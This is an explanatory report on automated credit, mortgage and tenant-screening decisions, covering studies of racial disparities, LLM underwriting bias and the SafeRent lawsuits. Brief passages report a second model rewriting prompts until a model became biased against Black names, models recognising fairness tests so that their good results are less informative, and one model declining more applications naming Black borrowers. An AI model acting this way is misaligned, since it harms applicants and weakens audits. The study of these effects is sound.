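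Blattner and Nelson (2021) found this problem among US mortgage applicants in *How Costly is Noise?*. They used credit records for 50 million people and an earlier version of the same score. They included applicants whom lenders had refused a mortgage by checking whether those people later repaid other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for people on low incomes.

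Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy by training separate models for each group and giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but the gap hardly changed. Differences in the credit files, such as how many loans they covered, how many years they went back, and whether they recorded past defaults, explained about half of it.

They then built an economic model of a mortgage lender to estimate how the missing information affects approvals. If scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the increase in approvals for minority applicants would come from approving people who were worth lending to but had been refused. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that the lender knows which group's scores are less reliable. The model also leaves out interest rates.

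The two studies disagree in places. Bakker and colleagues report that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. They also find that Black 30-year-olds have about 10 accounts on their credit files, compared with 11 for White 30-year-olds, so thin files may matter less in the whole population than among mortgage applicants. Mortgage applicants tend to have better credit than the general public, which could explain some of the difference in results.

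A score can overstate Black borrowers' creditworthiness on average and still lead a lender to refuse a Black applicant who would have repaid. Adding race to the model corrects the average but gives the lender almost no new information about that applicant.

### Accuracy: software against loan officers

These comparisons are with a perfect lender, but the realistic alternative to software for many lenders is a loan officer. The best evidence comparing the two comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied one of the ten largest US auto lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. The lender assigned each application at random to the software or to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealers led to roughly 140,000 loans.

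Loans underwritten by the software earned 2.7 percentage points more profit than the 26.4% earned by loans that people underwrote, a relative increase of 10.2%. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative decrease of 6.8%. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The software's advantage grew with riskier borrowers and with loans whose outcome was hard to predict, even though these are where one might expect an experienced person to help most.

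Part of the explanation is that underwriters had reasons to work around the lender's rules. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value (more than $12,500 for a $10,000 car). Just below that threshold, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate and had a better chance of winning the loan from rival lenders. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters made many risky loans in this range, at unusually low rates. After three years, the software's loans in the same range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The lender might have closed some of this gap by changing how it rewarded its staff.

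Borrowers also paid 0.44 percentage points more in annual interest on the software's loans, so some of the extra profit came from customers, and the higher profit doesn't show that they were better off. The comparison includes only loans the lender made, about 7% of applications, so it doesn't show how the refused applicants would have done. It also covers only one lender and began during an economic expansion, when a model trained on recent loans should do well.

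Neither side of the experiment had a person check the software's advice. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

Using software to make lending decisions may also change how borrowers behave. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a game in which people were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm. Participants said the lender had put in little effort. Auto-loan defaults were lower with software, however, so if this effect exists in real lending, the software's other advantages outweighed it there.

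On the evidence from this lender, software predicts repayment better than loan officers working under ordinary commercial pressures. It is less clear how much better the software is than a well-run team with good incentives.

### Access: who gets a loan at all

Automation can help people get loans even when it doesn't predict anything. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government set up in March 2020 to help small businesses survive the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, and the government fixed the size of each at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll. The government also guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders had no default risk to assess. But they received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose which firms to serve.

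Online lenders, which had automated the most, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms. The share was 3.3% at small banks, which relied more on staff, and 6.2% at the four largest banks. Online lenders made 17.4% of all loans but 53.6% of loans to Black-owned firms.

Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to borrow from an online lender. The difference fell to 12.1 points when Howell and colleagues compared similar firms in the same places. Much of the original gap came from firm size and location rather than prejudice. Black-owned firms tended to be small and in areas with few banks, and automated lenders could make small loans profitably and didn't depend on local branches.

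A comparison of small banks gives stronger evidence that automation itself mattered. Some of these banks handed their paperwork to an outside software provider partway through the program. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms started at 4.4% and rose 6 percentage points more than at similar banks that did not. After adjusting for the type of firm and loan, the difference was about 4.3 points.

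The other comparison uses about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent firms to different lenders almost at random. The owner's race made no difference to a firm's chance of getting a loan from an online lender it was sent to. Black-owned firms sent to a conventional bank, however, were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan there and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender.

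Howell and colleagues found that automation had a larger effect in areas with more racial hostility, which they measured in several ways, including racist internet searches and tests of bias. This fits the idea that software removed some discrimination by staff. They also found that differences in fraud or in firms' income couldn't explain the results.

The study's setting was unusual, though, because the software mostly checked documents such as payroll records. A lender that must also predict default could bring back disparities through its scores. The researchers inferred most owners' race from names and locations. One author works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and another was an unpaid contractor there.

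Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–Algorithmic Bias* that human evaluators on a small-loan platform favoured female applicants, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about women's creditworthiness. If software replaced those evaluators, some women could be refused loans they would otherwise have got. The effect of automation on access to loans therefore depends a good deal on which people it replaces and how those people made decisions.

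### Fairness: which errors matter

Findings about fairness depend on what one thinks a lender owes its applicants. Coots and colleagues ask whether people with the same risk pay the same price. By that standard, the platform treated women worse than men and Black borrowers better than others. Another standard could compare how often the platform refuses good borrowers in each group.

These standards can conflict even when the scores are perfect. In the example with groups A and B, 942 people from A and 904 from B would repay a loan. The lender refuses 170 of those in A, or 18%, and 340 of those in B, or 38%. It has treated everyone according to their true risk, yet someone from B who would repay is about twice as likely to be refused. The lender could equalise these rates only by using different cut-offs for the two groups or by refusing people from A whom it wants to accept.

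Bakker and colleagues find signs of the same conflict in real scores. Black people had worse outcomes than White people with the same score, which suggests that Black people's scores were too high. But in the same data, Black people had started with lower scores than White people with the same later repayment record, which suggests that their scores were too low.

At age 30, 73% of Black Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White Americans. Differences in income and wealth account for at most about a third of this gap. Bakker and colleagues followed children whose families moved and estimate that childhood surroundings explain more than half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. They think the same may hold for the racial gap, but their evidence there is weaker. Even if a credit score predicted repayment perfectly,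 some people would still pay more to borrow because of where they grew up.

Blattner and Nelson argue that collecting more data would help some of the good borrowers whom lenders now refuse. But it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap in credit scores between Black and White Americans. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the average gap would grow from about 100 points to about 130 if scores reflected everything race predicts about repayment.

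## Mortgages: automated underwriting and its results

Most US mortgage lenders sell the loans they make or have the government insure or guarantee them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy mortgages. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans to people with small down payments and lower credit scores, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees loans to military families. Only about 20% of mortgages stay with lenders outside these programs, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). So a lender uses an automated underwriting system to check both whether the borrower is likely to repay, based on a risk model, and whether the loan meets the investor's or insurer's rules.

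### From application to sale

Suppose a nurse wants to buy a $300,000 house with $30,000 of her own money. She would borrow the other $270,000, so her loan-to-value ratio would be 90%. She earns $6,000 a month, and her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be $2,400, so her debt-to-income ratio would be 40%.

The nurse first contacts a lender, which checks her credit score and takes her word for her income and savings. At this prequalification stage, the lender may discourage people with low scores or too little cash from applying. She then submits a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements. A loan officer helps her complete it but doesn't make the final decision.

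The lender enters her details into Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's system and the one lenders use most. Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor and the FHA's scorecard use similar factors. Fannie Mae keeps DU's algorithm secret but publishes a list of the factors it uses. DU uses the length of her credit history, late payments, the share of available credit she has used, recent credit applications and past foreclosures, all from her credit record. It also uses the two ratios, the savings she would have left, the type of property, the length of the loan and whether anyone is borrowing with her. Fair lending rules bar these systems from using race or close stand-ins for it, such as ZIP code.

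DU then makes two assessments. A statistical model estimates the risk that she will fall behind on the mortgage, and a set of eligibility rules checks the loan against Fannie Mae's limits, such as its maximum loan size. She needs to pass both to get the finding "Approve/Eligible". Someone with an excellent credit record who passes the first can still fail the second by asking to borrow too much. The finding comes with conditions, including the documents the lender must collect to prove her figures.

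An underwriter at the lender then checks her income, savings and job, and applies the lender's overlays, which are extra requirements of its own. For example, the lender might want six months of savings when DU required only two. The underwriter can refuse a loan that DU recommends or approve one that it doesn't, perhaps because the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment. If the underwriter approves, the nurse signs the loan, and the lender sells it to Fannie Mae and lends the money to the next borrower.

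DU and its counterparts also influence loans that lenders never sell. Bhutta and colleagues found that 77% of the mortgages lenders kept on their own books had gone through one of these systems.

### Why lenders are stricter than the software

When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae, it promises that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules and that the information in the file is accurate. If Fannie Mae later finds that either was untrue, it can make the lender buy the loan back. This is called repurchase risk. A repurchase tends to be expensive when the borrower has stopped paying.

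A lender that follows a favourable finding mainly has to answer for the data and documents it supplied. If it approves a loan despite an unfavourable one, it also has to defend its own judgment of the borrower, or keep the loan and take the loss if she defaults.

Suppose the lender earns $2,700 from making and selling the nurse's loan, and would lose $67,500 if it had to buy the loan back. If the chance of a repurchase is 0.5%, the expected cost is about $338, and the loan is still profitable. The lender breaks even at a 4% chance, and at 5% the expected cost is $3,375, more than the loan earns.

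Refusing her costs the lender at most $2,700, so it has far more to lose from a bad approval than from a bad refusal. It therefore uses its discretion mostly to refuse. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders refused applicants of every race more often than the automated systems would have, and they name fear of repurchases as one reason for overlays. They also question whether overlays are always justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

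Fannie Mae reduces this liability when it can check a borrower's income or savings electronically against an outside source. Newer kinds of AI could increase the liability again. In the opinion piece *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, Chang (2026) warns that a lender may be unable to defend itself against a repurchase claim if its AI doesn't give the same output each time.

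### What changed in January 2026

A May 2026 article from WTOP reported that Fannie Mae had added machine-learning models to DU that January. Fannie Mae's documents from the time describe other changes:

- Fannie Mae's *DU for Government Loans Integration Impact Memo* (2026) announces an update on the weekend of January 24 to support changes by the FHA and VA.
- Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026), dated January 28, lists changes for March that concern manufactured homes, renovation loans and small second homes on the same plot.

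The claim about January is therefore unconfirmed. A later release note from Fannie Mae (2026) lists a change to DU's "Risk and Eligibility Assessment", but for June. The article may also have the year wrong, because Fannie Mae updated DU's risk model in January 2025. HousingWire reported that this release, version 12.0, used newer data on how loans had performed and offered new ways to assess people with little or no credit history.

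In November 2025, Fannie Mae also stopped requiring a minimum credit score for loans that go through DU. The minimum had been 620, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. That minimum only determined whether DU would assess a borrower, because DU estimates risk from the details of the credit record, not the score. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicts a negligible effect on the number of favourable findings.

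Fannie Mae says DU has used its own risk models for more than 25 years, although the WTOP article describes the early systems as algorithms that checked whether an application met certain criteria. Switching from an older statistical model to machine learning could make DU more accurate and its findings harder to explain. The switch would have less effect on who decides, because a model trained on past loans already produces the finding.

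In April 2026, Fannie Mae also issued a governance framework for companies that use AI or machine learning to make mortgages or collect payments on them. Freddie Mac had already set such rules, according to *Fannie Sets Guardrails for AI/ML* (Hollier, 2026).

### Approval in minutes

Better, an online lender, says its system typically makes a decision in 2 minutes and 24 seconds and can do so in 45 seconds. A consultant told WTOP that Better and its rival Rocket Mortgage "will approve you in eight minutes now". According to the WTOP article, approval by a human underwriter can take up to 45 days.

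These figures come from the company and the consultant, and the comparison treats a preliminary approval as if it were a finished loan. Before the nurse can buy the house, the lender has to verify her income, determine what the house is worth and confirm that the seller owns it. Bhutta and colleagues note that loans that pass automated underwriting can still fail because the lender can't verify the borrower's income or the appraisal comes in low. A two-minute approval means she will probably get the loan if everything she entered turns out to be true.

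Lenders have a strong reason to automate the rest. Making a mortgage cost about $11,600 in 2023, and about two-thirds of that was labour, according to Freddie Mac figures in the WTOP article. Some banks use AI only to prepare the file. An executive at Univest, a mid-Atlantic bank, said his staff use it to make sense of complex tax returns, but "Obviously, a human is making the decision." That human may still depend heavily on the AI's summary. If the AI misses a self-employed applicant's second source of income, the underwriter sees an overstated debt-to-income ratio and refuses the loan for what looks like a good reason.

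### Valuing the house by software

An automated valuation model estimates a home's price from facts such as its size, age and location and from recent sales nearby. It is faster and cheaper than an appraiser's visit, but it can't account for unrecorded details, which may include a new kitchen or a leaking roof, and it has little sales data where few houses sell. If buyers have historically paid less for homes in Black neighbourhoods, a model trained on those sales will reproduce the discount in its estimates.

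A fairly small valuation error can change the loan. If the model values the nurse's house at $285,000, which is 5% too low, her $270,000 loan is 94.7% of the estimated value instead of 90%. To stay at 90%, she can borrow only $256,500, so she needs another $13,500 in cash. An estimate that is too high makes a loan look safer than it is. If an owner refinances a $300,000 house that the model values at $315,000, a 90% loan comes to $283,500, which is 94.5% of what the house is worth.

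A rule that US regulators adopted in 2024 requires lenders that use these models for certain mortgage decisions to have quality controls. The controls must promote accurate estimates, guard against manipulated data and conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule sets no maximum error, so a lender has considerable freedom over how accurate a model needs to be.

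### Do people or software cause the gap in refusals?

Underwriters who can overrule the software could use that freedom to discriminate. Bhutta and colleagues tested whether they do, using confidential records of nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The records include credit scores, the automated recommendation and the lender's decision.

Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. If lenders had followed the software, which doesn't use race, they would have refused fewer applicants overall, but the gap would still have been about 9 points.

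Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, the gap between Black and White applicants was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when the researchers also adjusted for credit score, the two ratios, income, loan size, lender, county and month. With the same adjustments, the gap with White applicants was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. These gaps appeared whether or not the software had recommended approval, so lenders were more likely to approve White applicants against its recommendation and to reject minority applicants it had recommended approving.

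Even this may overstate discrimination. The software was itself 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants who looked identical in the data. It must have been responding to something the researchers couldn't observe, such as savings. Lenders that are strict about savings would then refuse more Black applicants without considering race. The researchers found this pattern among the 100 largest lenders, where the strictest had the largest unexplained gaps and the most lenient had almost none. The strict lenders' loans also performed somewhat better than expected, which suggests these lenders were detecting real risks.

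The explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software's recommendations showed almost no unexplained gap for them. Gaps at individual lenders also varied considerably around the averages. For each of the three minority groups, at least ten of the largest lenders had an estimated gap of 4 points or more.

The study also relies on each application as the lender recorded it. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or to information they couldn't verify. If a loan officer follows up on a missing pay stub for one applicant but not for another, the second applicant's file stays incomplete and the refusal looks justified. Bhutta and colleagues found no sign that lenders understated minority applicants' incomes, but they found that minority borrowers got worse service.

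### Why other studies found larger gaps

Munnell and colleagues (1996) made the best-known earlier estimate, using detailed records from the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues think the gap has shrunk since then because lenders comply better with the law. They also discuss much larger recent estimates by Bartlett and colleagues (2022) and Giacoletti and colleagues (2023).

| Study | Adjusts for credit history? | Unexplained gap in refusals |
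|---|---|---|
| Munnell and colleagues | Yes | About 8 points |
| Bartlett and colleagues | No | 7–10 points |
| Giacoletti and colleagues | No | 7 points |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Yes | 1–2 points |

The Markup, a US news organisation, started a public version of this argument in 2021 with an analysis of lenders' refusals. The mortgage industry replied that the analysis lacked important variables, and the public version of the mortgage data does omit credit scores.

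Data that leave out credit scores can show a racial gap in refusal rates even when a lender treats applicants with the same score alike. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants with low scores and 5% of those with high scores, whatever their race. If 40 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 White applicants have low scores, the lender refuses 15 Black applicants and 10 White ones. Someone who can't see the scores finds a gap of 5 percentage points, which would disappear if they could compare applicants with the same score.

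But adjusting for scores can also hide some kinds of unfairness. Blattner and Nelson found that thin or inaccurate credit files give some good mortgage applicants low scores. After the adjustment, those scores fully explain the refusals. The adjustment would also hide the unfairness of an overlay that hurts minority applicants without reducing losses. Bhutta and colleagues deliberately measure only disparate treatment, so rules that apply to everyone could still do a good deal of harm.

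Giacoletti and colleagues also disagree with Bhutta and colleagues about disparate treatment. They estimate that it accounts for at least half of their 7-point gap, or 3.5 points, which is well above what Bhutta and colleagues find for all unexplained causes together. The estimate is based on how the timing of loan closings within each month differs by race. An applicant's creditworthiness should not depend much on the day of the month, so this method relies less on credit scores, and better data on them wouldn't fully settle the dispute.

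### Prices at online and other lenders

Bartlett and colleagues avoided the problem of missing risk factors by studying prices on government-guaranteed loans. The lender on such a loan shouldn't lose money if the borrower defaults, so it has no obvious reason to charge a riskier borrower more than the guarantor requires. Minority borrowers still paid more. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, report that Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at over $450 million a year. For some types of loan, the differences were about as large at fintech lenders, which rely on algorithms, as at other lenders. A lender that uses algorithms can charge a borrower more without ever meeting her, for example if it has found that people like her rarely compare offers.

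Part of the difference may come from borrowers' choices about "discount points", which are fees paid up front in return for a lower interest rate. If White borrowers buy points more often, they will have lower rates even when every lender offers everyone the same deal. Bhutta and Hizmo made this argument in a separate study of FHA loans.

Recent estimates of the price gap vary. After adjusting for risk, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid 0.01 percentage points more in interest and Hispanic borrowers 0.02 points more, or $1–2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Their up-front fees were also $40–80 higher. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, cite research that estimates the interest gap at 0.07–0.08 points. Even that is small for each borrower, but it totals about $765 million a year across all minority borrowers.

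*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. Fuster and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if mortgage lenders moved to machine learning. As Bhutta and colleagues summarise one result of that study, the move could slightly reduce gaps in refusals, but the gains were uneven across groups.

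Better predictions can have this effect without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a simple model estimates that 100 applicants, 50 White and 50 Black, each have a 5% risk of default. A better model finds that 60 of them have a risk of 3% and 40 have a risk of 8%, so the first group gets lower interest rates and the second gets higher ones. If the low-risk group includes 40 of the White applicants but only 20 of the Black applicants, most of the savings go to White applicants. A few people whom the old model turned away might also now get a loan.

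### Language models as underwriters

Lenders don't normally let a general-purpose language model decide on mortgages by itself. Researchers have tested what might happen if lenders did, partly because lenders already use these models for related work.

The most complete experiment is by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or White with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

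The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labeling an applicant as Black reduced approval about as much as a 120-point drop in a White applicant's credit score. The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points for approval and 0.47 for interest, and the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years on an average loan.

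The researchers ran the same test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most approved them less often. The exceptions were a 2023 version of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 models, which approved nearly everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to almost all of the applications that named a White borrower, but to only 74% of those that named a Black one. If a lender had used it, Black applicants would have faced delays before getting a decision.

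A real lender wouldn't put race on the form, so the researchers also tested more realistic signals. Applicants with distinctively Black names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often and got interest rates 0.10 points higher. The suggested rate was 0.06 points higher when the application named the city with the largest share of Black residents in a state than when it named the city with the smallest. These effects are much smaller than the effects of stating race, but names and addresses are hard to keep out of a mortgage file.

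The 2024 version of the study reports that the model's approvals matched real lenders' decisions 92.3% of the time. But the lenders approved 92% of those applications, so a program that always approved would have done about as well. The model's interest rates are better evidence that it could assess credit risk, because they were strongly correlated with real rates and helped predict which borrowers would fall behind.

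### Can an instruction fix it?

Bowen and colleagues repeated their main test with one added sentence telling the model to "use no bias" in its decision. The gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, from 0.35 points to 0.14. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

Cook and Kazinnik doubt that instructions solve the problem, because they think an instruction may mask the bias and leave its source in the model. They also found racial gaps in the five models they tested, all of them open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. They instead tried adjusting the numbers the model computes internally to cancel out the effect of race. This reduced the gaps by a third on average and by 70% at best. On these figures, it isn't clearly better than a plain instruction, though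 the two studies used different models and tests.

A newer experiment gives some support to the worry about masking. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black or a White name. The models treated both groups equally. Inside Google's Gemma 3, though, the numbers representing the two kinds of application grew increasingly different as they passed through the model. The researchers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds by multiplying the average difference by up to 40 and adding it back into those numbers.

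No ordinary application would push a model that hard, so this doesn't show that the model discriminates in normal use. A more worrying result in practice is that a second language model rewrote the instructions step by step until the first model became biased against Black names, even without an explicit request for biased results. A lender that keeps changing its instructions to meet a business goal might introduce a similar bias by accident, and a fairness test of the original instructions wouldn't detect it.

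The latest models look better in at least one test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models fictional applications in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage that differed only in the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being first on a list had about as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured.

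This may reflect real progress, but names had only a small effect in the 2024 experiment too, and this test used consumer-credit files rather than mortgage files. It also couldn't rule out a small penalty when models ranked loan applicants against each other. When applications differed in only one detail, the models usually identified the exercise as a fairness test, so their good results in those cases are less informative.

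Lenders are more likely to use language models to read documents than to approve loans, but names can also affect how the models read those documents. Toles and colleagues inserted payments into bank statements, each labelled as an ordinary US bank transfer from a named person. Seven models classed transfers from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases. For other names, the rate was 58.3 percentage points higher on average. The researchers' own agent cut this difference to 33.1 points. In a real application, such a flag could lead to extra questions about where the down payment came from, and an underwriter who read only the model's summary wouldn't know that a relative's name had caused the flag.

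## Renting: tenant scores and rent-setting software

Like a lender, a landlord choosing a tenant wants to know whether the applicant will keep making monthly payments. Many landlords pay a screening company to search an applicant's records and return a recommendation, often just "accept" or "decline". Landlords can also buy software that recommends how much rent to charge, which affects what every tenant in a building pays.

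### From a name to a recommendation

Screening starts when a leasing agent enters an applicant's details into the screening company's system. The company searches credit files, eviction cases and criminal records for that person. It then turns what it finds into a score, or filters the records using rules the landlord has chosen, and compares the result with the landlord's settings.

SafeRent Solutions, a US company formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, has sold both kinds of product, and two lawsuits have revealed an unusual amount about how they work. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) describes the SafeRent Score as the tenants who sued over it understood it. The score runs from 200 to 800. It combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and past evictions, weighting each by how well it predicts "lease performance".

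Each landlord sets a minimum score for approval and can also set a lower range for conditional approval. If the minimum is 550 and the conditional range is 500–549, an applicant who scores 530 might get the apartment by paying a larger deposit. The landlord can't change the formula, and SafeRent doesn't reveal how much each factor counts, so the landlord chooses the minimum without knowing why one applicant scores 540 and another 560.

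CrimSAFE, the company's criminal-record product, gives the landlord more control. It searches over 800 jurisdictions, and the landlord decides which records matter, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). One landlord could look only for felony convictions from the past five years. Another could count every conviction from the past 99 years and every charge from the past seven, including charges that never led to a conviction.

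### How a bad record becomes a refusal

A search of eviction records can attach a stranger's case to an applicant. Say 200 women named Maria Garcia live in a region, and 40 of them have an eviction case. A search by name alone finds a case for all 200 and is wrong about 160 of them. Requiring a matching birth date would remove most of these errors, but it would also miss every real case in which the court recorded no birth date. If landlords complain more about bad tenants than about good applicants who were wrongly screened out, a screening company has some reason to prefer the name-only search.

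A record can mislead even when it belongs to the right person. A landlord files for eviction over late rent, the tenant pays the next week, and the court dismisses the case, but the filing may stay in the court's records. If the screening company counts filings and ignores how they ended, the tenant's score might fall from 560 to 490. The landlord in the earlier example would see only "decline", not that the case had been dismissed.

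Mikhail Arroyo suffered a brain injury in an accident in 2015. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen, asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, screened him with CrimSAFE, which returned "Record(s) Found", and refused him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Carmen learned about the charge only in December, and in April 2017 she found out that it had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let him move in that June, 14 months after refusing him and ten days after a hearing on her discrimination complaint.

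CrimSAFE shows every user the full record by default, but WinnResidential had switched this off for on-site staff because its executives feared that agents would let their commissions influence the decision. This was a reasonable precaution against careless approvals, but it meant that the leasing agent couldn't follow the report's instruction to verify that the record applied to the applicant. The agent couldn't have explained the refusal to Carmen Arroyo either, and simply told her that the answer was no.

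Staff told a mother to get the screening report from CoreLogic, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). CoreLogic first asked for a power of attorney, which her son could not grant, and later for a copy of her court certificate with a visible seal. WinnResidential said it didn't know "the exact details" of each refusal because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

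### The case against the SafeRent Score

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black renters, sued SafeRent in Massachusetts in 2022, alleging that its tenant score took no account of their housing vouchers. Under a voucher, a public agency pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent and Douglas's about 57%. The average voucher covers over 73%, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented the two renters.

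On a $2,000 apartment, a voucher like Louis's would pay $1,380 a month and leave her to pay $620. If she has a 10% chance of missing her payment in any month, the landlord's expected loss is $62 a month. For a tenant with no voucher and a 5% chance of missing a payment, it is $100. The voucher holder is twice as likely to miss a payment but costs the landlord less in unpaid rent. These figures leave out damage to the apartment and the cost of an eviction, which a voucher doesn't reduce.

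The second complaint was about race. The tenants cited figures from October 2021 showing a median credit score of 725 for White consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. About 18% of White consumers and 45% of Black consumers had subprime scores. If a landlord refused everyone with subprime credit, 82% of White consumers and 55% of Black consumers would pass, so the Black pass rate would be 67% of the White one.

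SafeRent objected that the tenants had no data on who got housing, and that credit history was only one part of its formula. The first objection is serious because voucher holders all have low incomes, so the racial gap in credit among them could be much smaller than in the whole population.

Louis's experience shows how a landlord can treat a recommendation as final. Metropolitan Management Group refused her application and wrote that "the third-party service" had denied her tenancy. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up paying $200 a month more for an apartment with fewer amenities in an area with more crime.

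Landlords set the minimum score and sign the lease, so "cannot" probably described Metropolitan's policy rather than a limit in the software. Douglas's landlord, which also used SafeRent, reversed its refusal after a local housing group helped her appeal.

### Can tenants sue a company that rents no homes?

SafeRent (2022) argued in its brief that fair housing law does not apply to a company that "does not make housing decisions". In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement arguing that the law covers tenant screening by algorithm.

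In July 2023 Judge Kelley let the discrimination claims proceed. The Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and she noted that this isn't limited to acts by landlords. She reasoned that if SafeRent alone controlled the scores and landlords relied on them, as the tenants alleged, it "effectively controls the decision". She also rejected the argument that the tenants had to show how much each factor in the score mattered, because SafeRent kept that secret. But she dismissed their claims under the state's consumer-protection law because they had not alleged conduct bad enough to violate it.

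At that stage Kelley had to treat the tenants' factual claims as true, and SafeRent settled before a trial could test them. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) limits the company's total payment to $2.275 million. Up to $1.1 million of this was for the tenants' lawyers, and the rest covered payments to tenants and the cost of running the settlement.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts dismissed the claims against SafeRent and bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of the company's liability. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory or whether it accurately predicted how voucher holders would behave as tenants.

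The settlement also changed what SafeRent sells, for five years:

- With the "affordable" version of its score, SafeRent gives landlords the underlying records but no score and no accept-or-decline recommendation.
- With its other versions, the landlord must certify that the applicant isn't using a voucher. Otherwise it gets the records alone.
- SafeRent can use a new score for these applicants only after an outside organisation has validated it, in most cases the National Fair Housing Alliance.

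Fortune (2024) also reported the limits on scoring voucher holders, which the agreement doesn't confine to Massachusetts. The parties filed the agreement in March 2024, and SafeRent had to make the changes within a year of signing, so the terms should still apply in late 2026 and expire in 2029 or 2030.

After these changes, SafeRent no longer gives landlords a ready-made answer, so someone at the landlord's office has to read the file. But that person may reach the same answer anyway. SafeRent can still pass on an ordinary credit score, and a landlord that refuses everyone below 620 would turn away many of the same people. SafeRent also doesn't have to check whether a landlord's certificate is true.

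### Why the same company won in Connecticut

The Arroyo case went to trial, and CoreLogic won on the claim of racial discrimination. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result. The court agreed with Kelley that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a company that isn't a landlord, but it found that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because WinnResidential had chosen which records to search for, who could see them and whether to reject the applicant.

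Carmen Arroyo's lawyers argued that CoreLogic could have kept old records and charges without convictions out of its product, but the court said federal law lets the company report them. The lawyers also compared CoreLogic to a biased supervisor whose false complaints lead an unsuspecting executive to fire someone. The court rejected this comparison too, because the records were accurate and WinnResidential had set the policy of refusing applicants over them.

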